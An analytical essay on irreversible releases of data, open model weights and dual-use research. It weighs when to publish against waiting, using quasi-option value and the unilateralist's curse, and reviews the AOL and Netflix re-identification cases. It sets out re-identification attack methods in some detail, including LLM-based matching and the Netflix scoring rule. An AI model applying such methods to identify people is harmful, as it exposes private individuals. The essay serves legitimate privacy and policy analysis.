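# Publishing data, model weights and dual-use research when future AI may extract more from them

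## Why some publications cannot be taken back

When an organisation publishes a dataset, an AI model or a research finding, people it does not know get copies that it cannot take back. If it instead keeps the material on its own computers and only lets people query it there, it can later cut off access. In November 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Google's language model Gemma of generating a false and defamatory claim about her. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers who reach it through their own programs. Gemma is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, the trained parameters that turn an input into an output, and then run and modify it. Google could not delete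 the copies that people had already downloaded.

An irreversible release is a publication after which the publisher can no longer remove all copies or control their use. For AI models, the proposal *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls that are lost. The host of a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, but it loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. The new holder can retrain that copy for another purpose, remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out.

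After releasing a model's weights, a developer still has some weak signals of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that let a developer trace a modified model to its source, and inferences from the abuse of similar hosted models. These may help a developer detect misuse, but they don't let the developer stop it.

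### Why takedowns fail

A takedown removes material only from the places where the publisher knows it is, so copies elsewhere survive. DukeMTMC, a dataset for training systems that track people across cameras, consisted of footage that eight cameras on the Duke University campus recorded in 2014 without the consent of the people filmed. It was taken down on 2 June 2019, after the *Financial Times* had reported on it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that the dataset and its derivatives were still free to download, and that scientists kept publishing work that used them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that file-sharing sites also kept two other withdrawn image collections available, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, and that within months of the withdrawals the three datasets had been used in hundreds of published papers. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*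 (2024), three of six high-profile withdrawals, including DukeMTMC, came with no stated reason, which gave researchers with old copies little cause to stop using them.

Retracted articles continue to circulate in the scientific literature and appear in policy documents and on social media, as *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) describes. A retraction withdraws the journal's endorsement, but a reader who has learned a method from the article still knows it.

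Copies can spread faster than a publisher can remove them, even when it acts at once and has the law on its side. In the spring of 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) put the leak at about 512,000 lines. The security firm Trend Micro found that within hours there were copies in thousands of repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic pulled the faulty package and sent copyright notices. One programmer then used AI tools to rewrite the code's functions in other programming languages, so that the information would stay available without the risk of a takedown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) noted that this version also became popular. A copyright notice covers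 the text of a program, so it does little to stop someone who can easily produce a different text that does the same job.

Some mirrors are meant to keep files available after their publisher removes them. Pirate Face, whose front page is titled *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, offers open models and datasets through torrents, a form of file sharing in which users download from one another instead of from a central server. The site can't guarantee that a torrent will last forever, because it stops working when the last person with a full copy stops sharing it, but the original publisher can't control when that happens.

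Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, judge that removal from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a rehosted or locally stored copy. A takedown therefore prevents much of the harm that would come from thousands of casual users, but very little if one determined person is enough to cause it. Its value also depends on the host's diligence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety guardrails removed, and many were still there in November.

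### How published material comes to reveal more

Permanence matters more because a publisher cannot tell on the day of release everything that the material will ever yield. Later inference is what people or AI systems can extract from published material after its release, through better methods, more outside data or lower cost. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, states that the likelihood of re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to the person it describes, typically rises over time as techniques improve and more information becomes available.

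The effect of better methods is easiest to see when researchers run an old and a new technique on the same data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 profiles from the professional network LinkedIn and, after removing names and links, tried to find the same people among about 89,000 accounts on the discussion site Hacker News. The older technique, adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings, compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. With the threshold set for 99% precision (the share of guesses that are right), its recall (the share of findable targets it found) was 0.1%.

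The newer technique had a language model summarise each person's posts, converted the summaries into numerical vectors and searched for the nearest matches. At the same precision, this search alone had a recall of 4.4%. When further language models picked the most likely of the top hundred candidates, checked that choice and gave it a confidence rating, recall on the same posts rose to 45.1%.

The targets were people who had once linked the two accounts themselves, so they were probably easier to find than someone who is trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall may be too high for the real world. The test also assumed that every target had an account in the pool. If only a fraction π of them do, precision becomes

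precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

where t is the recall, m the share of findable targets for whom the attacker names the wrong account, and f the share of unfindable targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all. Take invented values of t = 0.5 and m = f = 0.05. If half the targets are findable, 83% of the guesses are right. If one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 9%, and ten out of eleven people named are the wrong ones. An attacker can counter this by guessing only when very confident, at a price in recall. In a separate experiment on Reddit users, the researchers estimated that their method would still find at least 9% of findable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That is bad news for anyone who relies on being a needle in a haystack.

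More outside data can expose a record that no method could have exposed before. Auxiliary data is outside information that an attacker combines with a release to identify people. In an example from the guidelines, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total, which reveals nobody's salary. Internal reports show that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team with a salary bill of €480,000. Anyone who sees both the published total and the reports can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The publisher of the total may have no control over when the internal figures become known. The EDPB recommends safety margins for this reason, and names data leaks as one way in which an outsider's knowledge can suddenly grow.

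Two profiles of the same person are much easier to match when they have more in common. In a test on Reddit film forums, Lermen and colleagues split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them again. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who keep posting under their own names therefore add to the data that could identify them in releases made years earlier.

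Lower cost matters as a source of later inference, even though it reveals nothing that a patient human could not have found. The researchers say the language models used signals that a skilled investigator would also recognise. Most people were protected because nobody would spend hours on them, which the paper calls "practical obscurity". In another of its experiments, an AI agent with web search received stripped-down descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly and gave 25 wrong answers. Each attempt took minutes and cost between $1 and $4.

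If a human investigator needs five hours per person at $50 an hour, investigating everyone in a dataset of 10,000 people costs $2.5 million. Hardly anyone has a reason to pay that for records of ordinary lives, so a publisher might assume in good faith that no one will bother. That assumption depends on the price staying high. If AI can do the same work for $1 to $4 per person, the total falls to between $10,000 and $40,000. An attacker then no longer has to choose a victim in advance and can investigate everyone in the dataset, including people nobody would have thought worth investigating.

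The EDPB says in its guidelines that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably cut the time and cost further, including the time it takes to gather scattered public information. It also warns against relying on a lack of motive, which is hard to establish and may change. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best language models struggled to re-identify people in anonymised court decisions. But the study tested only the models of its day, and the decisions will still be public when better models arrive.

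### What is at stake for data, models and findings

The typical harm from later inference on a dataset about people is exposure. Someone links a name to a medical history or a set of private opinions, and the person named can do little, because they cannot change their history as they could a password.

The main concern with publishing model weights is added capability for misuse. Developers test a model before release using the methods available then, but Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for a specific task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Anyone who has the weights can apply new techniques as they appear, so these tests may understate what the model will later be able to do. Publishing weights can also expose personal information, because large models sometimes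 retain details of individual training records.

Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, is a worry because a finding can supply a missing step in a dangerous procedure. A paper that solves one part of the procedure adds little danger while the other parts are out of reach, but much more once later work has supplied them. The re-identification study is an example. It described the attack and its success rates, on the grounds that the capability already existed and that users and platforms needed to know, but its authors withheld the code and the processed data, which would have made the attack trivial to repeat on others.

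Later inference also brings benefits, by the same routes as the harms. The Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements published in 1936, became a standard test for classification algorithms that nobody had yet conceived of. Open weights let people with small budgets adapt a model to a neglected language or a medical task, run it without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and search it for flaws that the developer missed. A publisher who withholds material also gives up these uses, which are no easier to foresee than the harms.

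### Forms of release and the control each leaves

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees of openness for AI models, from fully closed to free publication of weights, data and code. Four degrees are enough to compare models with datasets and findings.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What control remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing | Full control, barring theft, leaks and mistakes |
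| Query service | Answers to their questions | The provider can limit, monitor, change or close the service, but cannot take back answers |
| Vetted access | Approved users work with the material under the holder's conditions | The holder can log the work, check results before they leave and end access, but cannot take back results that have left |
| Full publication | A complete copy | None over the copies; the publisher can issue corrections and ask hosts to remove files |

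Full publication is the hardest kind of release to reverse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says a model's release becomes irreversible once its weights can be downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which weighs the benefits of openness as well as its risks, also calls the release of weights irreversible. Publishing only totals and averages does not avoid the problem. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that anyone can copy a statistical table as freely as a file of records, and that several tables from the same source can together reveal more than each does alone. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published output, addresses that risk but makes the output somewhat less accurate.

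The intermediate forms of release leak a little information. A user of a query service can store the answers and attack them years later with a stronger method, even if the service has since closed, and can get around a query limit by using many accounts. Vetted access gives better protection when approved users work inside a secure environment and a reviewer checks every result before it leaves, an arrangement that Brännvall and colleagues call an airlock. Sending an approved partner a copy under contract gives much weaker protection, because the partner may later suffer a breach or acquire new auxiliary data, and the original holder can only try to enforce the contract.

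The closed forms of release let the holder respond to new risks. The EDPB advises anyone who processes anonymised data to reassess the likelihood of re-identification from time to time, and a service operator who finds a worrying result can tighten the controls or close the service. As Brännvall and colleagues note, reassessment cannot correct anything once records or weights are published, so every protection has to be in place before release. A holder who starts with a query service or vetted access can still publish in full later, after seeing what new methods extract. AI developers who widen access in steps rely on this. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of waiting that comes from learning something before an irreversible choice.

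## The value of waiting, in a two-period model

The idea of quasi-option value came from work on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop a tract of wild land before anyone knows what it would be worth in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both studies found that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will build too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

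Using the average treats the later decision as if it had to be the same whatever happens. A planner who leaves the forest standing can find out what it is worth and then decide whether to keep it or build. If the planner has already felled it, they can't act on that information, so only waiting preserves the value of being able to respond.

Michael Hanemann, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), worked out how this value relates to the value of information in general. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the definition as a difference:

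quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

In both terms the planner waits in the first period. The terms differ only in whether new information can affect the choice in the second period.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the idea to a partly hypothetical case, a wild relative of corn that grows in Jalisco, Mexico, and might yield a perennial crop. They estimated the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value still came to $328 million, so a planner should develop the land immediately only if doing so brought at least that much extra benefit in the first period.

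### Publishing now or later

The same model applies to publication, with release taking the place of building. In an example with invented numbers, publishing a dataset brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, in whatever unit the holder uses to compare benefits and harms. With probability 0.3, strong later inference arrives in the second period and causes harm of 60 if the data are public. A holder who waits learns at the start of the second period whether it has arrived.

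| Choice | First period | Second period, harmless (0.7) | Second period, harmful (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −50 | 2 |
| Wait, learn, publish only if harmless | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 10 | −50 | −8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now is worth 10 + 10 − 18 = 2, where 18 is the expected harm, 0.3 × 60. It therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares it with never publishing. But waiting and learning is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 5 more than publishing now, even though the holder gives up the whole first-period benefit. If the holder could learn nothing by waiting, the best choice after waiting would be never to publish, which is worth 0, so publishing now would be better. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 7 − 0 = 7.

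That 7 can be read as a tax. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development that corrects the decision of a planner who ignores learning. A publisher that ignores what it might learn compares 2 with 0 and would publish. A tax of 7 on publishing lowers the 2 to −5, so the publisher waits.

Publishing now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the first-period benefit is 20 instead of 10, perhaps because researchers need the data at once during an epidemic. The quasi-option value is still 7, but publishing now is worth 12. With a first-period benefit of b, publishing now is worth b − 8, so it is better than waiting whenever b exceeds 15. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to correct a critic who had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net advantage of preservation,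 which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher, who treat irreversibility as a cost to weigh and not a prohibition.

The decision depends in a similar way on the probability of harm, p. Publishing now is worth 20 − 60p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so waiting is better once p is above 0.2. Under the ordinary analysis, release is worthwhile until p reaches one third, so the prospect of learning reverses the decision when p is between 0.2 and one third. Above one third, the expected harm is enough reason not to publish now, though the prospect of learning is still a reason to reconsider later.

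Finance has a closely related idea. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most business investment is largely irreversible but can wait for better information. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck treated the chance to invest as something like a financial option, which its owner gives up by investing. Traeger shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from the quasi-option value. Their option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, which is the best result available with the freedom to wait and learn minus the best result available if the choice is now or never. Here that is 7 − 2 = 5.

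The two measures lead to the same decision if used properly. Traeger's rule for quasi-option value is to act now only if the ordinary net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus whatever the option to act later would be worth without learning. In the example, the net benefit of 2 is less than 7 + 0, so the holder should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use as a rule, since any positive value means wait. In this example it also equals the most the holder should pay for research that will reveal the danger in time, so the holder could spend up to 5 on attacking its own data.

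### Vetted access and the risk of a leak

So far the holder has had to choose between giving the data to everyone and giving them to no one. Vetted access lets some of the benefit through while the holder learns. Say that it yields 60% of the first-period benefit, but that there is a 10% chance of a leak at the end of that period. If the data stay secure, the holder starts the second period as if it had waited, with an expected value of 7. If they leak, they are public whether or not they prove dangerous, and the second period is worth 10 − 18 = −8. The total is

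6 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 8 = 11.5

which beats waiting (7) and publishing now (2) by a wide margin. Vetted access also raises the bar for immediate publication. The first-period benefit would now have to exceed 33.75, where 15 was enough before.

Vetted access is worth 13 − 15l, where l is the probability of a leak, so it beats waiting only while l is below 0.4. Health data have leaked from vetted access. Since l is the chance that at least one approved user loses control of a copy, it grows with every user the holder admits. If each of 50 users has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, l is 0.39, just under the limit. The calculation also slightly overstates the value of vetted access, because it assumes that honest researchers would get as much from leaked data as from an official release.

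If the probability of a leak is 10%, vetted access is better than waiting as long as it delivers more than 15% of the first-period benefit. It may well deliver that much even with a slow application process and a secure computer that is awkward to use.

### When somebody else may publish

A holder often isn't the only one with the material. Suppose a rival publishes the same thing at once with probability q. If the rival does so, the outcome is worth 2 whether or not this holder waits. If the rival doesn't, waiting is worth 7. The advantage of waiting over publishing is therefore

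(1 − q) × 5

At q = 0.8 the value of waiting is only 1, so a small loss from delay may tip the decision towards publishing. The same reasoning appears in the debate over releasing AI model weights.

The formula treats the rival's release as a complete substitute, so it sets the marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with material available elsewhere, at zero once the rival has published. That is reasonable for an identical file, but a rival's rough version of a finding may leave out the step that matters, and then holding back still has some value. Holders who want to publish anyway can also easily overestimate q. And if every holder expects the others to publish, they may all do so, and each will have helped create the probability it took as given.

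### The unilateralist's curse

With more holders, the question becomes whether all of them will hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any single member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want the common good, but each may misjudge what it requires. If each of N holders has an independent probability p of wrongly judging release to be good, the chance that at least one publishes is

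1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten holders each have a 10% chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The other holders cannot undo that release by waiting. Each holder therefore gains less from waiting, since there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine publishes. This reduces the advantage of waiting from 5 to about 1.9.

This can happen even if none of the holders is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each person sees the true value of an action plus a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a lone decision-maker wrongly acts about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four acts is about 50%.

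Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that one group's judgement settled the matter for everybody, not that publishing was a mistake.

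They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. The most obvious way to do this is for the holders to share their evidence and discuss it. But they may not know of one another, and sometimes the evidence is itself what they should not spread.

A holder who cannot talk to the others can still correct for its own optimism by estimating the release's value as if it were the most optimistic of the group, since that is when its decision makes the difference. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, the holder should act only if its own estimate exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two decision-makers and 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this sort of calculation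 well.

Their remaining remedy is for holders to keep their own opinions but let a rule decide whether to act on them. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the bias, because the decision would depend on one judgement instead of many that could each be wrong. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, when no vote is possible, to publish only if a majority would probably agree. Under the model's assumptions, if ten holders vote and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong together is about 1 in 7,000.

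Both the 65% and the 1 in 7,000 assume that the holders' errors are independent, which they rarely are. Holders who have read the same papers and run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10% with or without a vote. Shared blind spots therefore reduce both the curse and the benefit of voting. This matters especially for later inference, where the most likely mistake is failing to imagine a method that nobody has invented yet.

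The curse also applies when a release needs everyone's consent, because one mistaken objector can block it. If each of ten review committee members has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be dangerous, and each has a veto, the committee blocks 65% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues cover these cases too, and under their principle a lone objector should give way just as a lone publisher should.

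Deference can also suppress good publications, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted with some embarrassment that, under their principle, Galileo might have had to obey the Church. They also warned that better coordination helps groups that are already powerful. This matters for publication because the people who hold damaging information are often the ones it would damage.

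Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may remember rebels who succeeded better than those who failed, and that other pressures towards conformity may once have been so strong that the curse was a useful counterweight. They suspect that these pressures are now weaker in science, where originality wins prizes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It argues that punishment, loyalty and lack of funding still hold people back, that a general rule of deference would slow progress in most fields, and that anyone who opposes an action should point to its specific harms. It adds that people already understand the dangers well in areas such as weapons technology.

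The post is right about many fields, but it is less convincing about later inference. Nobody can point to the specific harm of a method that does not yet exist, so requiring specifics would favour release in nearly every such case. Ellsberg's case is different because his colleagues were judging information about their own side's conduct, and a wider vote might have gone the other way. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the electorate need not be limited to those able to act, and that there is a moral case for including the people affected. For a dataset about patients, that would mean asking patients, who may be more cautious than the researchers or, if they have the disease in question, much less cautious.

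### Where the argument for waiting weakens

Waiting has value only if the holder might learn something that could change its decision. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, points out that the prospect of learning has no value if nothing a planner might discover would make them regret the early choice. The OECD, which advises governments on policy, likewise treats the chance to learn as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

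Partial learning may not be enough either. In the worked example, the holder finds out for certain whether the data are dangerous. Suppose instead that its tests detect a real danger with probability d and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 7 − 15(1 − d), which beats publishing now only if d is above two thirds. That is a demanding standard when the danger is inference by later methods, because a dataset that resists today's attacks may still fall to a later one. The holder can wait again, but it loses another period's benefit each time and may never learn enough.

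Some things can be learned only by publishing. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is an oil company that cannot tell what lies under the seabed until it drills. If the holder of the dataset could learn nothing without a public release, the best plan might be to publish part of it. Suppose the holder would learn as much from publishing a tenth of the data as from publishing all of it, and that benefit and harm both shrink in proportion. Publishing a tenth now and deciding about the rest later is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5, against 2 for publishing everything and 0 for publishing nothing. If half the data were needed, the plan would be worth 4.5. Fisher and Hanemann think such learning is less common than it looks, because separate research can often supply the answer. They are probably right about re-identification, since a holder can invite attackers to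 work on the data inside a secure environment. Unforeseen good uses are much harder to discover that way.

When the early release can vary in size, the prospect of learning more can even favour releasing more. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition for when it favours a larger early action and when a smaller one. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state it in terms of J(x, ξ), the best expected value of the second period given an early action of size x and the beliefs ξ that the decision-maker then holds. Better information calls for an early action no larger than before if the slope of J with respect to x is a concave function of ξ, and no smaller if it is convex. They discuss a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. When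 workers are a poor substitute for machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, since without them it could not take advantage of a high price.

A publisher can be in the same position. If the first-period benefit in the example is 5 instead, publishing now is worth −3, and a holder who expects to learn nothing never publishes. The holder could also release a small sample early. This subtracts 1 for work and risk, but it lets outside researchers build tools that raise the second-period benefit of full publication from 10 to 12. Without learning, the sample is wasted, because full publication still has a negative expected value. With learning, the holder publishes only in the harmless case, and the plan is worth 0.7 × 12 − 1 = 7.4, slightly more than the 7 from waiting without releasing a sample. The prospect of learning therefore leads the holder to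 make an early, irreversible release that they would not otherwise make.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Narain and colleagues argue that economists had overstated the exceptions, and that the genuine ones are somewhat special cases. A related paper, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, identifies one, which arises when a decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A hospital that needs an answer this year might be an example.

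Delay also has irreversible costs. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem for pollution. Uncertainty about environmental damage is a reason to emit less today, but money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. A secure facility for vetted access is the same kind of investment. In the example, there is a 70% chance that it will turn out to be unnecessary because the data are harmless and can be published in full. Building it is still better than simply waiting if it costs less than 4.5, the difference between 11.5 and 7.

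The example already counts the first-period benefit as lost, and that loss is as permanent as a leak for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives. Delay may also reduce the data's later benefit, as experts move on or the records go out of date. Waiting would still be better than publishing now unless delay destroyed more than about 71% of the second-period benefit.

The holder may also never return to the question. In *Regulatory real options*, the American research centre CGO applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to regulation and notes that rules are rarely repealed. A decision to withhold can persist in the same way, because the people who made it leave and nobody gets credit for reopening it. If the chance that the holder properly reviews the decision is r, waiting is worth 7r, and it beats publishing now only when r exceeds 29%. A fixed review date with a named person responsible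 for it may raise the value of waiting more than a better estimate of the harm would.

The probability of 0.3 is the least well-supported number in the example, because nobody has a record of how often methods that do not yet exist turn out to be dangerous. Break-even points help a little, since the holder only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.2. A holder who can only say that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 can compare the extremes. At 0.1, publishing now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 9. At 0.4, publishing now is worth −4 and waiting is worth 6. Within that range, waiting is worth at most 5 less than publishing, while publishing is worth up to 10 less than waiting, so a holder who wants to limit the worst mistake would wait.

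Bouglet and Vergnaud (2000), in *Une approche non Bayesienne de la theorie des irreversibilites decisionnelles*, rework the theory without the usual assumption that decision-makers have definite probabilities, and separate the effect of irreversibility from that of information. But a holder who drops probabilities altogether and looks only at the worst conceivable outcome will reject even vetted access, because of the small chance of a leak followed by a disaster, and will seldom publish anything.

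Finally, the example adds up benefits and harms as though one person received both. But a publisher may gain citations, customers or goodwill while strangers bear the harm. If the publisher counts only a share s of the harm to them, it values publishing now at 20 − 18s, which is more than it expects from waiting whenever s is below 72%. A publisher can therefore care a good deal about the people in its dataset and still release too early.

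It is just as possible to wait too long. An official who will be blamed for a leak, but get little credit for discoveries that others make with the data, may count all of the harm and only half of the benefit. That official would publish at once only if the first-period benefit exceeded 33, whereas 15 would be enough for society as a whole. Even a publisher who counts everything at full value is deciding that one group's gain outweighs another group's loss, often without asking either group.

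## Search logs and film ratings published in 2006

In 2006 two American companies published large files of customer data with numbers in place of names. The internet company AOL released a log of web searches, and Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released film ratings for a public contest. Outsiders soon identified people in both files. Reporters traced one AOL user by reading her searches, while the attack on the Netflix data used a statistical method that works on many other kinds of data.

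### The AOL search log

AOL put its file on a new research website around 31 July 2006. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that the file held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts between March and May of that year. Each line gave a user number, the query and the time. If the user had clicked on a result, the line also gave the result's rank and the website's address. AOL had not removed names or places from the queries.

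All the searches from one account carried the same number. That made the file useful for studying how people rephrase a search, but it also joined three months of someone's searches into a single record. Barbaro and Zeller (2006) followed one of these records for the *New York Times* in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. The user had looked for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", for homes sold in a nearby housing development, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when a reporter read her part of the list.

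Arnold's record also included searches for hand tremors, dry mouth and "bipolar". She said she looked up medical conditions for her friends, but a stranger might have concluded that she was seriously ill. An attacker can therefore identify someone correctly and still draw false conclusions about them, which they may never get a chance to correct.

MediaPost's *AOL Search Data Released* (2006) reported that hardly anyone noticed the file until bloggers found it over the weekend, and that AOL had taken it down by the night of Sunday 6 August. The World Privacy Forum puts the removal a day or two later. People had already made copies, which were circulating on the file-sharing network BitTorrent by about 8 August. A day later, websites let anyone search the log by keyword or user number. AOL told Barbaro and Zeller that it normally kept each user's search history for one month, but copies of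 the published log are still available two decades later.

AOL's head of technology left, and the company dismissed the person responsible and stopped releasing such data. As a result, researchers did not get the further collections the website had promised, including queries from news and video searches.

It is unclear how many people the log exposed. The World Privacy Forum cites a press report that a confidential annex to another complaint identified 10 to 15 people. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on published data, Powar and Beresford (2023) note the criticism that this is a tiny share of 650,000 users and that the method would not scale. That criticism was fair when a person had to read each record, but now that there are cheap AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested, the 2006 count is a poor guide to what someone could extract from the same file.

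### How the Netflix attack worked

On 2 October 2006, Netflix published 100,480,507 dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of the total, and offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It assured customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and the dates, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the file, because it was only a sample and the company had altered some of the data.

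Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. They imagined an attacker who knows a few of the films someone has rated, with rough ratings and dates, perhaps from a chat at the office. This is enough to find the person's record because the data are sparse: each subscriber has rated only a small part of the catalogue, and most subscribers' lists of films are not closely similar to anyone else's in the file.

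A simplified version of their proof shows why so few films are needed. Suppose a stranger's record agrees with the attacker's information about any one film with probability q. If the films are independent, the expected number of strangers who agree on all m films, in a file of N people, is

N × q^m

If a stranger has a q = 0.1 chance of matching each film, the expected number of strangers among 480,189 people who match all eight films is 0.005, so anyone who does is almost certainly the target. Adding more people to the file gives very little protection, because with ten times as many, the attacker would need only one more film.

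Real information contains mistakes, so the attack does not require every film to match. It gives each record in the file a score, adding up the following for every film the attacker knows about:

w × (e^(−rating gap / 1.5) + e^(−date gap / 30))

The rating gap is measured in stars and the date gap in days. A film adds 2w to a record's score if both match exactly, and still adds 1.14w if the rating is one star off and the date is two weeks off. An error therefore lowers the score without ruling out the record.

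The weight w is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so a film that 100 subscribers rated has two and a half times the weight of one that 100,000 rated. Rarer films count for more because knowing that someone has seen an obscure documentary excludes far more people than knowing they have seen a blockbuster.

The attacker then accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise concludes that there is no match. Without this rule, the attacker would always name somebody, even though seven out of eight subscribers were not in the file. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the rule by deleting the target's record and running the attack again. The attack usually returned no match.

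| What the attacker knows | Share of subscribers identified |
|---|---|
| 8 films, of which 2 may be wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 films, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Even when two films did not identify someone, they narrowed the field from 480,189 people to the equivalent of about eight. Netflix's alterations made little difference because they affected so few ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the full rating histories of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have protected people better but damaged the patterns contestants needed.

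These percentages come from simulations in which the researchers took both the targets and the attacker's knowledge from the file itself. They show how easily someone who already knows a few of the films in a record can find it, but not how many subscribers have revealed that much.

### What the IMDb matches proved

To test whether public information was enough to identify people in the Netflix file, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared it with ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their own names. IMDb's terms restricted automated copying, so they checked only a few dozen users. Two of them matched Netflix records, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations over the next-best candidate. For nearly all the others, the lead was no more than 2 standard deviations.

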